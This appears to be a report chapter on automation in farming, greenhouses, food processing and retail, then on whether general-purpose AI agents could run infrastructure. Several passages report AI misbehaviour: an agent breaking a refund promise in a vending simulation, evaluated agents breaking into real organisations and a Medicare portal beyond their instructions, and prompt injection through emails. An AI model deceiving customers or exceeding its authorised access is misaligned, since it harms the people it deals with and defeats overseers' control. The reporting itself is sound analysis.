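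AI makes more of the decisions in spraying. On Deere's See & Spray machines, cameras along the boom photograph the ground, a neural network picks out the weeds, and a nozzle fires as it passes over each one. At 12 mph the boom moves more than 5 metres a second, too fast for a person to approve each shot. Deere says the system can halve herbicide use. A person still drives the sprayer, mixes the chemicals and decides when the wind is low enough to start.

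At harvest, the operator of a John Deere combine sets limits for lost grain, broken grain and foreign material, and the machine automatically adjusts five settings, such as fan speed, to stay within them (John Deere, 2026, announcement for the 2027 model year). The tractor that collects grain from the moving combine can already run without a driver. AGCO, a rival manufacturer, sells kits that automate this job and tillage on tractors farmers already own (*OutRun™*, 2026).

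Once the grain is in storage, conventional controllers run the fans and dryers using temperature and moisture readings. Deciding when to harvest is harder. Ten tonnes of corn at 20% moisture contain 8 tonnes of dry matter. At 15%, a common level for storage, the same corn weighs about 9.4 tonnes (8 ÷ 0.85), so the dryer has to remove about 0.6 tonnes of water. If the farmer waits, the sun will remove some of that water for free, but a storm may flatten the crop first.

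Deere introduced an AI assistant called JD in September 2026. Farmers can ask it about their fuel use, yields and the best time to harvest, according to The Iola Register's *John Deere expands reach into AI*. High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant that helps farmers* (2026) presents it as a tool that keeps farmers in control, which makes it assisted operation.

### Deere's 2030 target

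Igino Cafiero, who ran an autonomous-tractor startup that Deere bought in 2021, said Deere planned to have a fully autonomous corn and soybean system by 2030, covering "spring tillage, planting, spraying, harvest and fall tillage" (Precision Farming Dealer's *Deere fully autonomous corn soybean production system planned by 2030*). Deere's finance chief, Josh Jepsen, told investors that the company was committing to a "total autonomy and automation solution" for both crops in the US (Agri Marketing's *Deere Tells Investors It Expects Total Autonomy for Corn and Soybean Crops*). AGCO also aims to offer autonomy throughout the crop cycle by 2030.

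These are promises about what farmers will be able to buy. Deere could meet its target by offering a full set of driverless machines for sale in 2030, even if people still drove the machines on nearly every farm.

Of the jobs on Cafiero's list, tillage was the main one Deere was selling as driverless for these crops by 2026. The company refreshed its goals in January, and John Deere's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2026) sets measurable outcomes for 2030 in sales, profit margins, software users and "engaged acres". It lists autonomy among its broader aspirations, but gives no number or crop. This makes progress harder to check, though it doesn't prove that Deere has dropped the target.

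Deere does publish large figures for its connected machines and the land they work. Its chief executive told investors in December 2025 that Deere had connected over a million machines and covered 500 million engaged acres, according to AgTechNavigator's *John Deere highlights automation advancements, Brazilian innovation at investor day* (2025). An acre counts as engaged if Deere's software recorded at least one pass of a machine over it in the past year, but that machine may well have had a driver.

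Weak sales could also slow progress. Oitzman (2026), in *Deere faces headwinds in Q3 update and announces Reservoir R&D partnership*, reports weaker conditions in the division that sells Deere's autonomous machinery. Farmers also have reason to worry about depending on one supplier, because a breakdown in planting season can be very costly. In July 2026 Deere reached a proposed settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and five states, which had accused it of restricting access to repair tools and software.

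Only four growing seasons remain through 2030. Deere may well have driverless versions of all the main machines by then, but farmers are unlikely to be using them to grow most American corn.

### Crops grown with nobody in the field

In 2017, British engineers showed that machines could do every field job for one crop. In the Hands Free Hectare project, a team from Harper Adams University and the company Precision Decisions grew a hectare of spring barley in Shropshire without anyone entering the field. They fitted small conventional machines with drone autopilots, and used drones and a ground robot to collect pictures and samples. An agronomist studied these and decided what to spray.

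The field yielded about 4.5 tonnes, compared with the nearly 7 expected from conventional methods. A crop of winter wheat the next year yielded about 6.5 tonnes, closer to normal but still below the national average. The first year cost about £200,000, mostly for development, so that figure is a poor guide to what such farming would cost once the machines existed.

The team then moved to the Hands Free Farm, a 35-hectare site with several fields and ordinary obstacles. Economists at Harper Adams used the projects' data to model whole farms. They found that small autonomous machines could bring a medium-sized farm's costs close to those of a much larger one if a person supervised them for only about a tenth of the working time. Most of the saving disappeared if somebody had to watch constantly, so the need for supervision affects costs as well as safety.

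China has many more projects called "unmanned farms". At one of the best known, near Guangzhou, a team from South China Agricultural University has grown rice using driverless machines for ploughing, sowing, spraying and harvesting, and has reported yields above the local average. The figures for such farms come mostly from their developers, local governments and state media. There is little independent evidence on costs, breakdowns or how many technicians are on site.

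### The greenhouse competitions

Greenhouses provide the best controlled evidence, because researchers can give identical compartments to an algorithm and to experienced growers. Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has done this since 2018 in its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. Each team controls a 96-square-metre compartment remotely and tries to earn the highest net profit.

The algorithms choose targets for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, when to use the lamps and screens, and the time between waterings. A conventional climate computer receives the targets every five minutes and operates the windows, valves and other equipment. Growers normally choose these targets, so the competition tests whether an algorithm can replace the grower's judgement.

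In the first edition, five teams grew cucumbers for four months. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) reports that one team, Sonoma, made a profit of €24.78 per square metre, beating the growers' €21.18. The other four did worse, and the five teams averaged €16.89. One team fell to €7.38 after its connection failed and its plants got very little water for several days.

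Sonoma won mainly by using more artificial light. It spent about €2 more per square metre on electricity than the growers and earned nearly €6 more from cucumbers. Much of the plan came from human experts, since the team relied on a strategy written by hand and left out continuous learning. Hemming and colleagues point out that growers could copy the plan without using AI.

The algorithms did better in the second edition, in which all five teams made more profit from cherry tomatoes than the growers did (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020, *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*). The growers had one of the highest yields but used 33 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, while the winning team used 13. The growers also doubled the number of stems towards the end, which produced more fruit but raised their labour costs.

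Two of the five teams beat the growers by only €0.09 and €0.25 per square metre. Each strategy had one compartment, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. Every team also had people involved in its decisions, so the experiment compared growers with people assisted by AI. The winning margin of more than €3 is therefore good evidence for AI-assisted operation.

In the third edition, on lettuce, algorithms made the control decisions without people. They ran two crops, and *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) focuses on how they used 3D images to decide when to move the plants further apart. This time the organisers ran the comparison greenhouse themselves, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Succesfull first try out with autonomous lettuce growing*, so the algorithms weren't competing against commercial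 growers.

The fourth edition, in autumn 2024, is the strongest test of autonomy. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams lost access to their software after two weeks with the crop. The algorithms then ran the greenhouses until harvest, up to 80 days after planting. All six crops were profitable, including the one grown by the organisers' reference algorithm.

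| Edition and crop | Yield | Net profit of the AI teams | Net profit of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumber | Winner 6% above the growers | €7.38 to €24.78 per m² | €21.18 (growers) |
| 2019–20, cherry tomato | 12.9 to 14.4 kg per m², including the growers | €3.19 to €6.86 per m² | €3.10 (growers) |
| 2024, dwarf tomato | Equivalent to 30 to 45 kg per m² a year | €0.04 to €0.34 per m² a day | €0.13 (organisers' algorithm) |

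The winning team in 2024, IDEAS, harvested 219 grams of ripe fruit per pot in 70 days, with an average of 39.7 pots per square metre. That is 8.7 kg per square metre, or about 45 kg a year if the team could repeat the result all year. Commercial growers of ordinary cherry tomatoes typically get 30 kg. But even the lowest of the six results matched that figure, so the dense planting that dwarf tomatoes allow probably explains more of the high yield than the algorithms do. The trial also covered only an autumn crop, so it doesn't show how the system would perform in other seasons.

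All six algorithms harvested 5 to 11 days too late. IDEAS could have made 17% more profit by harvesting at the best time. The overhead cameras had a poor view of the lower fruit, so the algorithms had poor information about how much was ripe. The delay may also have been deliberate, since the scoring penalized an early harvest more than a late one.

The organisers allowed a few interventions. One algorithm used the weight of some pots to decide when to water. Its decisions went wrong after staff moved the plants, and it stopped watering entirely until its team stepped in. Two teams moved their harvest dates forward, one because its software was misjudging the redness of the fruit and the other because it feared damage from whiteflies.

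The profit figures leave out a lot of human work. In the first two editions, workers pruned the plants and picked the fruit by hand. In 2024, staff moved the pots, harvested the crop, searched the plants for pests and fixed equipment. The 2024 score also did not reflect how easy the plants were to handle, and the IDEAS plants had grown so tangled that staff struggled to move them.

### From competition to ordinary greenhouses

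Wageningen has continued this work in the AGROS project, which tests two kinds of controller on cucumbers. One is a digital twin that simulates the crop and picks the best strategy each day. The other is a learned controller trained on thousands of simulated crops. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS cucumber validation trial* describes the human opponents in the first trial as very experienced, above-average growers, which made the test fairer than one against average growers. The researchers concluded that autonomous control was feasible (Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses*).

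A second comparison ran from January to May 2026. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) explains that profit would depend only on the harvest and the cost of electricity, gas and carbon dioxide. This leaves out labour, one of the largest costs in a real greenhouse. The project's stated purpose is to support growers' decisions, although its subtitle includes the phrase "towards an autonomous greenhouse".

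Tencent, the Chinese technology company behind one of the 2018 teams, has tested its system in working tomato greenhouses in China. It reported yields about 10% higher and net profits 93% higher than those of expert growers. These are the company's own figures, and a percentage gain in profit can be large if the original profit was small.

All these controllers were built for one kind of greenhouse. There appears to be no published trial in which a general-purpose AI agent managed a commercial farm for a whole season. Such an agent would also have to buy seed, hire workers, deal with a sick crop and sell the harvest.

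### Milking cows and picking fruit

Milking robots have worked on commercial farms since 1992. A cow walks into the stall when she chooses, attracted by feed. The robot identifies her by her tag and lets her out if it milked her recently. Otherwise an arm cleans her teats, locates them with a laser or camera and attaches four cups. Each cup comes off when the milk stops flowing.

One milking robot typically serves about 60 cows. If each cow comes 2.5 times a day and takes seven minutes, the robot is busy for 17.5 hours a day. A person in a modern milking parlour handles more cows per hour, but with a robot, nobody has to be there at five in the morning. In an older study of a Spanish herd, the robot failed to attach the cups properly in 7.6% of milkings, but newer machines do better. The farmer fetches cows that stay away, treats sick ones and answers alarms, sometimes at night.

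Fruit picking has proved much harder to automate. Wageningen researchers reviewed 50 harvesting robots in 2014 and found that the robots picked 66% of the fruit they attempted, taking 33 seconds for each. A later European robot for sweet peppers took 24 seconds per pepper. It picked 61% of the ripe peppers when growers had arranged the plants to suit it, but only 18% in a normal crop. A kiwifruit robot in New Zealand took 5.5 seconds per fruit but picked only about half the fruit.

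These tests are several years old, and AI has become much better at recognising objects since then. Companies now offer commercial robots that pick strawberries and tomatoes, though most published performance figures come from the companies themselves.

Even a much better robot may not replace human pickers. Suppose a robot takes 6 seconds per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. It picks 480 fruits an hour, while a person who picks one every 2 seconds gets 1,800. If the robot works for 20 hours and the person for 8, the robot picks 9,600 a day and the person 14,400. Several cheap robots could make up the difference in speed, but somebody still has to go down every row for the 20% the robots miss, and that costs more per fruit than picking a full row.

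Climate control is easier to automate than fruit picking. A few sensors can measure the temperature and humidity of a whole greenhouse, and the physics is well understood. If the air gets too warm, the controller has time to open the windows before the plants suffer. A picking robot has to make thousands of separate decisions about fruits that differ in size and position, many of them behind leaves. It must grip hard enough to pull a fruit off without bruising it, and a bruise may show only days later. The milking robot avoids most of these problems because the cow walks to the machine herself and will return in a few hours if a milking fails.

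Growers can also change the plant to suit the robot. Dwarf tomatoes ripen nearly all at once, so a machine could harvest the whole plant without choosing individual fruits. This may be a quicker route to automation than building a robot hand as good as a person's.

### Vertical farms

Vertical farms go furthest in removing uncertainty from farming. They grow plants indoors on stacked shelves under electric lights, with no weather and few pests. Software controls the light, water and air, and in the most advanced farms machines also sow, move and harvest the crop. If removing uncertainty were enough to make food production autonomous, these farms should have been the first to succeed.

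Many indoor farming companies have failed. Fifth Season, a heavily automated farm near Pittsburgh, closed in 2022. AeroFarms filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and later emerged from it. Bowery, which investors had valued at $2.3 billion, shut down in 2024, and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in 2025 after raising nearly $1 billion.

Energy was a large part of the problem. In an industry survey published in 2021, vertical farms reported using an average of 38.8 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of produce, compared with 5.4 for greenhouses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $3.88 per kilogram compared with $0.54. The best vertical farms use much less, but they still pay for light that a field gets free. Vertical farms were also selling mostly salad leaves, which had to compete with cheap lettuce from fields. They had borrowed or raised money on the expectation of fast growth, and when interest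 rates rose in 2022, new money became hard to find.

Automation contributed to the farms' failures by making the buildings more expensive, and some firms also spent heavily on developing their own robots and software. But automation doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since the farms could grow good lettuce. The failures are weak evidence against AI control, but they show that an automated farm may be too expensive to keep open. Salad leaves also provide very few calories. Nobody grows wheat indoors commercially, because the electricity would cost many times what the grain is worth.

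### From the farm gate to the shop

Food factories are highly automated, mostly by conventional means. In a common type of pasteuriser, milk has to stay at 72°C for at least 15 seconds. If the temperature falls below that, a valve automatically sends the milk back for reheating. Mills, breweries and bottling plants run in a similar way, but staff clean the equipment, switch between products and deal with blockages.

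AI already helps sort food. Cameras inspect peas, nuts or potato chips as they fall past, and jets of air knock out the bad ones. Many newer sorters use neural networks to recognise defects. They reject thousands of items a minute without a person approving each one, and a mistake usually wastes only one item.

Meat cutting is less automated because carcasses vary. Chickens are fairly uniform, and machines can kill and gut more than 10,000 an hour on one line. Some lamb plants in Australia and New Zealand use X-rays to guide automatic saws. People with knives still do most of the work of removing beef from the bone, feeling where the bone is as they cut.

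Warehouses divide work between machines and people in the same way. At the British company Ocado's automated warehouses, software directs all the robots, which run across the top of a large grid, lift out crates of groceries and bring them to a picking station. Robot arms pack some of the products, and people pack those the arms can't grip reliably. Good technology doesn't guarantee a profit here either. In November 2025 the American grocer Kroger announced it would close three warehouses built with Ocado's system.

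Ordering is where AI has gone furthest in making commercial decisions. A supermarket's replenishment program typically uses a rule like this:

order = forecast demand + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock already on its way

A shop that expects to sell 120 bottles of milk before the next delivery and wants 30 in reserve needs 150. If it has 50 in stock and 40 on order, its ordering program orders the other 60. The sales forecast often comes from machine learning, and orders for routine products go out without anyone approving them. The British chain Morrisons reported up to 30% fewer gaps on its shelves after introducing such a system.

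The program depends on accurate records, as grid dispatch does. If the record shows 50 bottles but thieves have taken 20 of them, the program will order 60 when the shop needs 80. Staff therefore count the stock from time to time and correct the record. People also take over when demand changes in a way unlike anything in the data, as in March 2020, when supermarkets rationed goods that shoppers were hoarding. A cyberattack that shuts down the ordering system can also leave shelves empty.

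### 600 million farms

Nearly everything above describes large businesses in rich countries or in China. Researchers working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2021 that the world has about 608 million farms. Around 84% are smaller than two hectares, or roughly three football pitches. Many of the families who run these small farms have little money to invest, and a large driverless tractor can cost more than half a million dollars.

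The obstacle looks smaller when measured by land rather than by number of farms. Farms under two hectares cover only about 12% of the world's farmland, although they produce about a third of its food. The largest 1% of farms, six million in all, cover more than 70% of the land. Automating them would therefore affect most of the world's farmland, though much of that is pasture.

Most food output in rich countries could become largely automatic if autonomy spreads through grain, milk and food processing, even with people still picking soft fruit. Automating food production worldwide is much less likely, because it includes hundreds of millions of households who plant and weed by hand. Some will get automation as a service. In China, contractors already spray small rice fields with drones, so farmers can pay for an hour of work without buying the machine. The drones only do the spraying, and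 the farmers still run their farms.

### Where each stage stands

The table gives the most advanced operation in regular use, counting all software. Most farms and factories are well behind it.

| Stage | Step on the scale | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing crops and dates | Assisted | Make every important decision |
| Tillage | Supervised autonomous, and nearly unattended within a mapped field | Set up, refuel and move the tractor, and respond when it stops |
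| Planting, spraying and harvesting grain | Supervised autonomous for settings and steering | Ride in the cab, refill and check the work |
| Grain storage | Supervised autonomous | Load, inspect and sell the grain |
| Greenhouse climate and watering | Supervised autonomous | Prune, pick, look for pests and make repairs |
| Milking | Supervised autonomous, with a farmer on call | Fetch cows, treat illness and answer alarms |
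| Picking soft fruit | Mostly manual, with some supervised robots | Pick most of the crop |
| Food processing | Supervised autonomous | Clean, repair, change products and cut most beef |
| Warehouses and routine ordering | Supervised autonomous | Pack awkward items and handle unusual demand |

If only AI systems counted, weed spraying, food sorting, a few greenhouses and much of supermarket ordering would still qualify as supervised autonomous operation. Driverless tillage would also qualify, because the tractor relies on a learned vision system to detect when it should stop. Milking robots, dryers and most factory lines would not, because they already worked before modern machine learning.

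## Could general-purpose AI agents take over operations?

Most AI now used in grids, transport and farming was built for one job. But a single general-purpose model can write code, read an outage procedure, run a grid simulator and email a supplier, and a better version tends to do all of these better. AI agents might therefore take over control rooms without anyone first solving grid control, train dispatching and greenhouse management separately.

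The speed of improvement is the main reason to take this argument seriously. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating research at the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Even at the older pace, limits researchers measured in 2025 could be out of date well before 2030.

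### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses their times as a measure of difficulty. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work unattended.

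| Model | Release or first preview | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which estimated in January that the doubling time had been 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

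METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because the newest models fail too few of its tasks to show where their ability runs out. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The estimate for Opus 4.5 already ranged from under 3 hours to more than 12.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that AI models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

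The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human task times were consistently too long or too short.

Agents do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from data inside AI companies that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. By comparison, he puts METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at 4 hours.

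METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check, and real work often isn't like that. In the November update, METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). At the research group Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on real work tasks, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

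OpenAI's agents are still improving quickly at real work. Their success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% that autumn, according to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, probably the closest of these research tasks to watching a control room, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

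### One error every five days

A success rate of 80% would be hopeless for an operator who acts all day. Suppose an agent takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as switching a line or changing a power station's output, and gets 99.9% of them right:

expected errors per day = 200 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.2

An agent that takes 200 actions a day and gets each one right 99.9% of the time would make an error every five days on average, or 73 a year. It would get through a day without an error about 82% of the time (0.999 to the power of 200), so its owners would learn very little about its reliability from a successful demonstration lasting a day or two.

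METR doesn't publish a horizon even for 99% reliability, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending its curve gives a rough guess. If Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, its 99.9% horizon would be about one minute. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach an hour in about two years. But this extends the curve far beyond what METR has tested, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the curve fits badly for short tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes.

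The count of 73 errors also includes any that a person or another system would catch before they reached the grid. An agent can test each action in a simulator first, as the entry to the 2026 grid challenge did. If the simulator caught 99% of the errors, fewer than one a year would get through. But if 5% of the errors came from a faulty measurement that the simulator also used, it would miss all of those, and in total more than four errors a year would reach the grid. Improving the simulator would barely reduce that number, so the agent would need a second source of information about the grid.

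Many errors are also harmless or easy to undo. An operator who opens the wrong line can usually close it again, and a grid that meets the N-1 rule should survive the loss of that line in the meantime. Undoing an error helps much less if other lines trip within seconds, or if a missed watering has already killed a crop.

Handbooks of human reliability, developed mainly for nuclear plants, commonly assume that people get between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 routine steps wrong before anyone checks the work. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would be at the good end of that range. Control rooms already have second checks, interlocks and spare capacity to guard against human error, and most of these would work for an agent too. The calculation is therefore a strong argument only against giving an agent unchecked control.

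### AI agents in business

Shops run by AI are among the closest things to a test of whether an agent can run an operation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

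In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, AI agents start with $500 and run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It had been told to do whatever it took to make money, and Andon Labs reported that it promised a customer a refund and then deliberately didn't pay. It pursued its target well, but an agent running a grid with a cost target would also need to respect rules that its score didn't include.

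In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried this with real money. They put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with people to restock the shelves. The shop lost money in the first month, partly because Anthropic staff talked Claudius into discounts and it sold some items for less than they cost.

In a second phase, the companies used newer models and gave Claudius better tools and an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved, though The Decoder describes the manager's results as mixed. The agents also drifted into sending messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London, but that Claudius still couldn't reliably profit from even the most popular items.

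Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* quickly manipulated the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom, and it gave away most of its stock and ended up more than $1,000 in debt (Retail Customer Experience, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). Andon Labs still opened an AI-run shop in April 2026, and *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes AI-run stores and cafes by June.

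These agents kept businesses going for weeks or months, which is a real advance. But mistakes in these businesses had small consequences, since a bad snack order costs a few dollars and a shop can close for an hour without harming its neighbours.

### Agents that study the grid

No published test appears to have put a general-purpose agent in control of a working transmission grid. In the closest tests, agents do an engineer's analysis. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents, each built on a language model, on three planning studies. All four performed well overall, and in a study of uncertain conditions all reached the correct solution in three rounds of simulation.

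In one study, the agents had to find the power lines whose loss would do the most damage. The simulation program could find no workable way to run the grid without one of the lines. To a power engineer, that signals a possible blackout, which matters far more than a rise in cost. But the agents gave priority to cost because the instructions mentioned it first, and they missed that line. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished in the fewest rounds but failed to identify a critical outage. More specific instructions might have prevented this, and a conventional program that tried every line would have avoided the mistake.

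*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests agents on a harder search, for dangerous pairs of outages on a standard model grid with 39 buses. The grid's 46 lines and transformers can fail in 1,035 different pairs, and each agent can run only a limited number of simulations to check them. The benchmark penalises an agent for reporting that the grid is safe when it isn't. It also distinguishes the dangerous pairs an agent found from those it reported, because an operator can't act on a danger the agent leaves out of its answer. Agents differed in how well they reported their findings and in how many simulations they wasted on pairs they had already checked.

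Developers have mostly stopped asking the language model to do the calculations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes PFAgent, which turns a request in plain English into commands for an established power-flow program. eGridGPT and GridMind divide the work in the same way. The agents that missed the dangerous line also used an established program for their calculations, but made their mistake in choosing what to simulate.

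### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An agent authorised to control equipment also has to stay within that authority, and agents repeatedly failed to do so in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Configuration errors had left the evaluations not properly isolated from outside systems.

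The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another evaluation. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In another case, an agent went beyond its instructions and gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

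OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results on professional work and cost, which don't show whether the new model reliably stays within its authorised scope.

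The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) argue that the hacking incidents came down to poor security, and that calling these models "runaway" shifts responsibility from companies to their products (*「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, *MIT Technology Review*, Japanese edition). They are right that a company is responsible for what its evaluation connects to. But poor security better explains how the agents could reach real organisations than why they went ahead.

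Under either explanation, a grid or railway operator can't rely on a written instruction such as "change only the northern region". The agent's login should work only for northern equipment, and a separate system should reject any command outside agreed limits. These restrictions would also have to cover indirect access, such as the ability to change a setting that another program later reads. Unattended operation makes this harder, because an agent that handles emergencies needs broad powers when a mistake would do the most harm.

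### Speed, consistency and hostile text

An agent that runs several simulations and reads the results often needs minutes to reach a decision. That is fast enough to schedule repairs and perhaps to revise a dispatch plan, but too slow to replace a relay that acts in a tenth of a second or to redirect two airliners 19 seconds from collision. Smaller models respond faster but usually make more mistakes.

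The same agent can also give different answers to the same question, because most language models choose their words partly at random. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and varied on the rest. OpenAI reports that in one test of spreadsheet analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would do about as well (0.91 to the power of 5 is about 0.62). Engineers can turn down the randomness, but a small change in a question's wording may still change the answer. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that an agent would act the same way in service.

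Hostile text can change what an AI agent does, a problem that conventional controllers hardly have. A dispatch program treats everything it receives as data, but a language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence in a maintenance request or a supplier's email can act as an order. Developers train models to ignore such orders and filter the text models receive, which helps but gives no guarantee. An agent that reads only measurements would be much safer, but it would lose the ability to handle messy written information, which is what makes agents attractive.

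### Agents that write the controllers

Most of these obstacles shrink if the agent writes a conventional controller instead of operating the grid itself. It could test the controller on thousands of simulated emergencies and correct it when the grid changes. The finished program would act in milliseconds and could give the same output for the same input every time. It wouldn't read emails, so it couldn't be misled by instructions hidden in them. The agent could also spend a week getting the program right without causing a power cut.

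Parts of this already exist. *Agentic Application in Power Grid Static Analysis* (2026) describes agents that write and correct code for a standard grid-analysis toolbox. One proposed use is to quickly rewrite an outage study when operators need to examine a different kind of failure. The team behind the 2026 grid challenge entry used two general-purpose models to help with its code. Project Bluebird's developers took seven months to improve their air traffic program after instructors criticised it. An agent with a fast simulator could try many such revisions in a night.

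Code quality is still a concern because OpenAI's agents have a low success rate on some software for live systems. An agent that writes both a controller and its tests may also overlook the same rare event in both. Engineers can reduce that risk by writing the tests themselves and running each new version alongside the old one before it takes control. This requires people who understand the system well enough to know what to test, and they may become harder to find if agents do most of the engineering.

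Whether this would count as AI running the system depends on who decides to install new versions. If engineers review each version and choose when to install it, the grid runs on conventional automation that AI helped to build, much as it would if a contractor had written the code. If an agent rewrites the dispatch rules every night and installs them without approval, it decides how the grid will behave the next day, and it would be reasonable to say that AI was running the grid even though the agent never opens a breaker itself. A utility could move from the first arrangement to the second by approving updates with less and less scrutiny, without changing anything in the control room.

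## How do these networks fail, and what would AI control change?

Engineers design grids and transport networks to survive single faults, so a large failure usually needs several things to go wrong together. In a cascading failure, one fault overloads other parts, which fail in turn. In a common-mode failure, many units fail at the same time because they share software, data or a supplier. Controllers that each do their own job can also interact in ways that make the whole system work worse. And an automated system can meet conditions that its designers or training data didn't cover.

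Each has a documented recent case. These cases also test the idea that AI would make networks safer by reacting faster than people. In the two largest blackouts, slow human responses let problems build up, but fast automatic equipment carried out most of the collapse.

### An hour and a half without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It began in northern Ohio, on a grid run by the utility FirstEnergy. The official final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, attributes it to overgrown trees, poor planning, weak support from regional coordinators, and control-room alarms that had failed without the operators noticing.

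FirstEnergy's computers collected measurements from the grid and raised an alarm when equipment changed state or passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The bug was somewhere in about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). The main server failed at 14:41, and its work, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

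FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff didn't check with the operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generator, Eastlake 5, shuts down | Nobody studies what another loss would do |
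| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones at 14:32, but the operators have no record of a trip |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and trips at 44% of its rating | No alarm |
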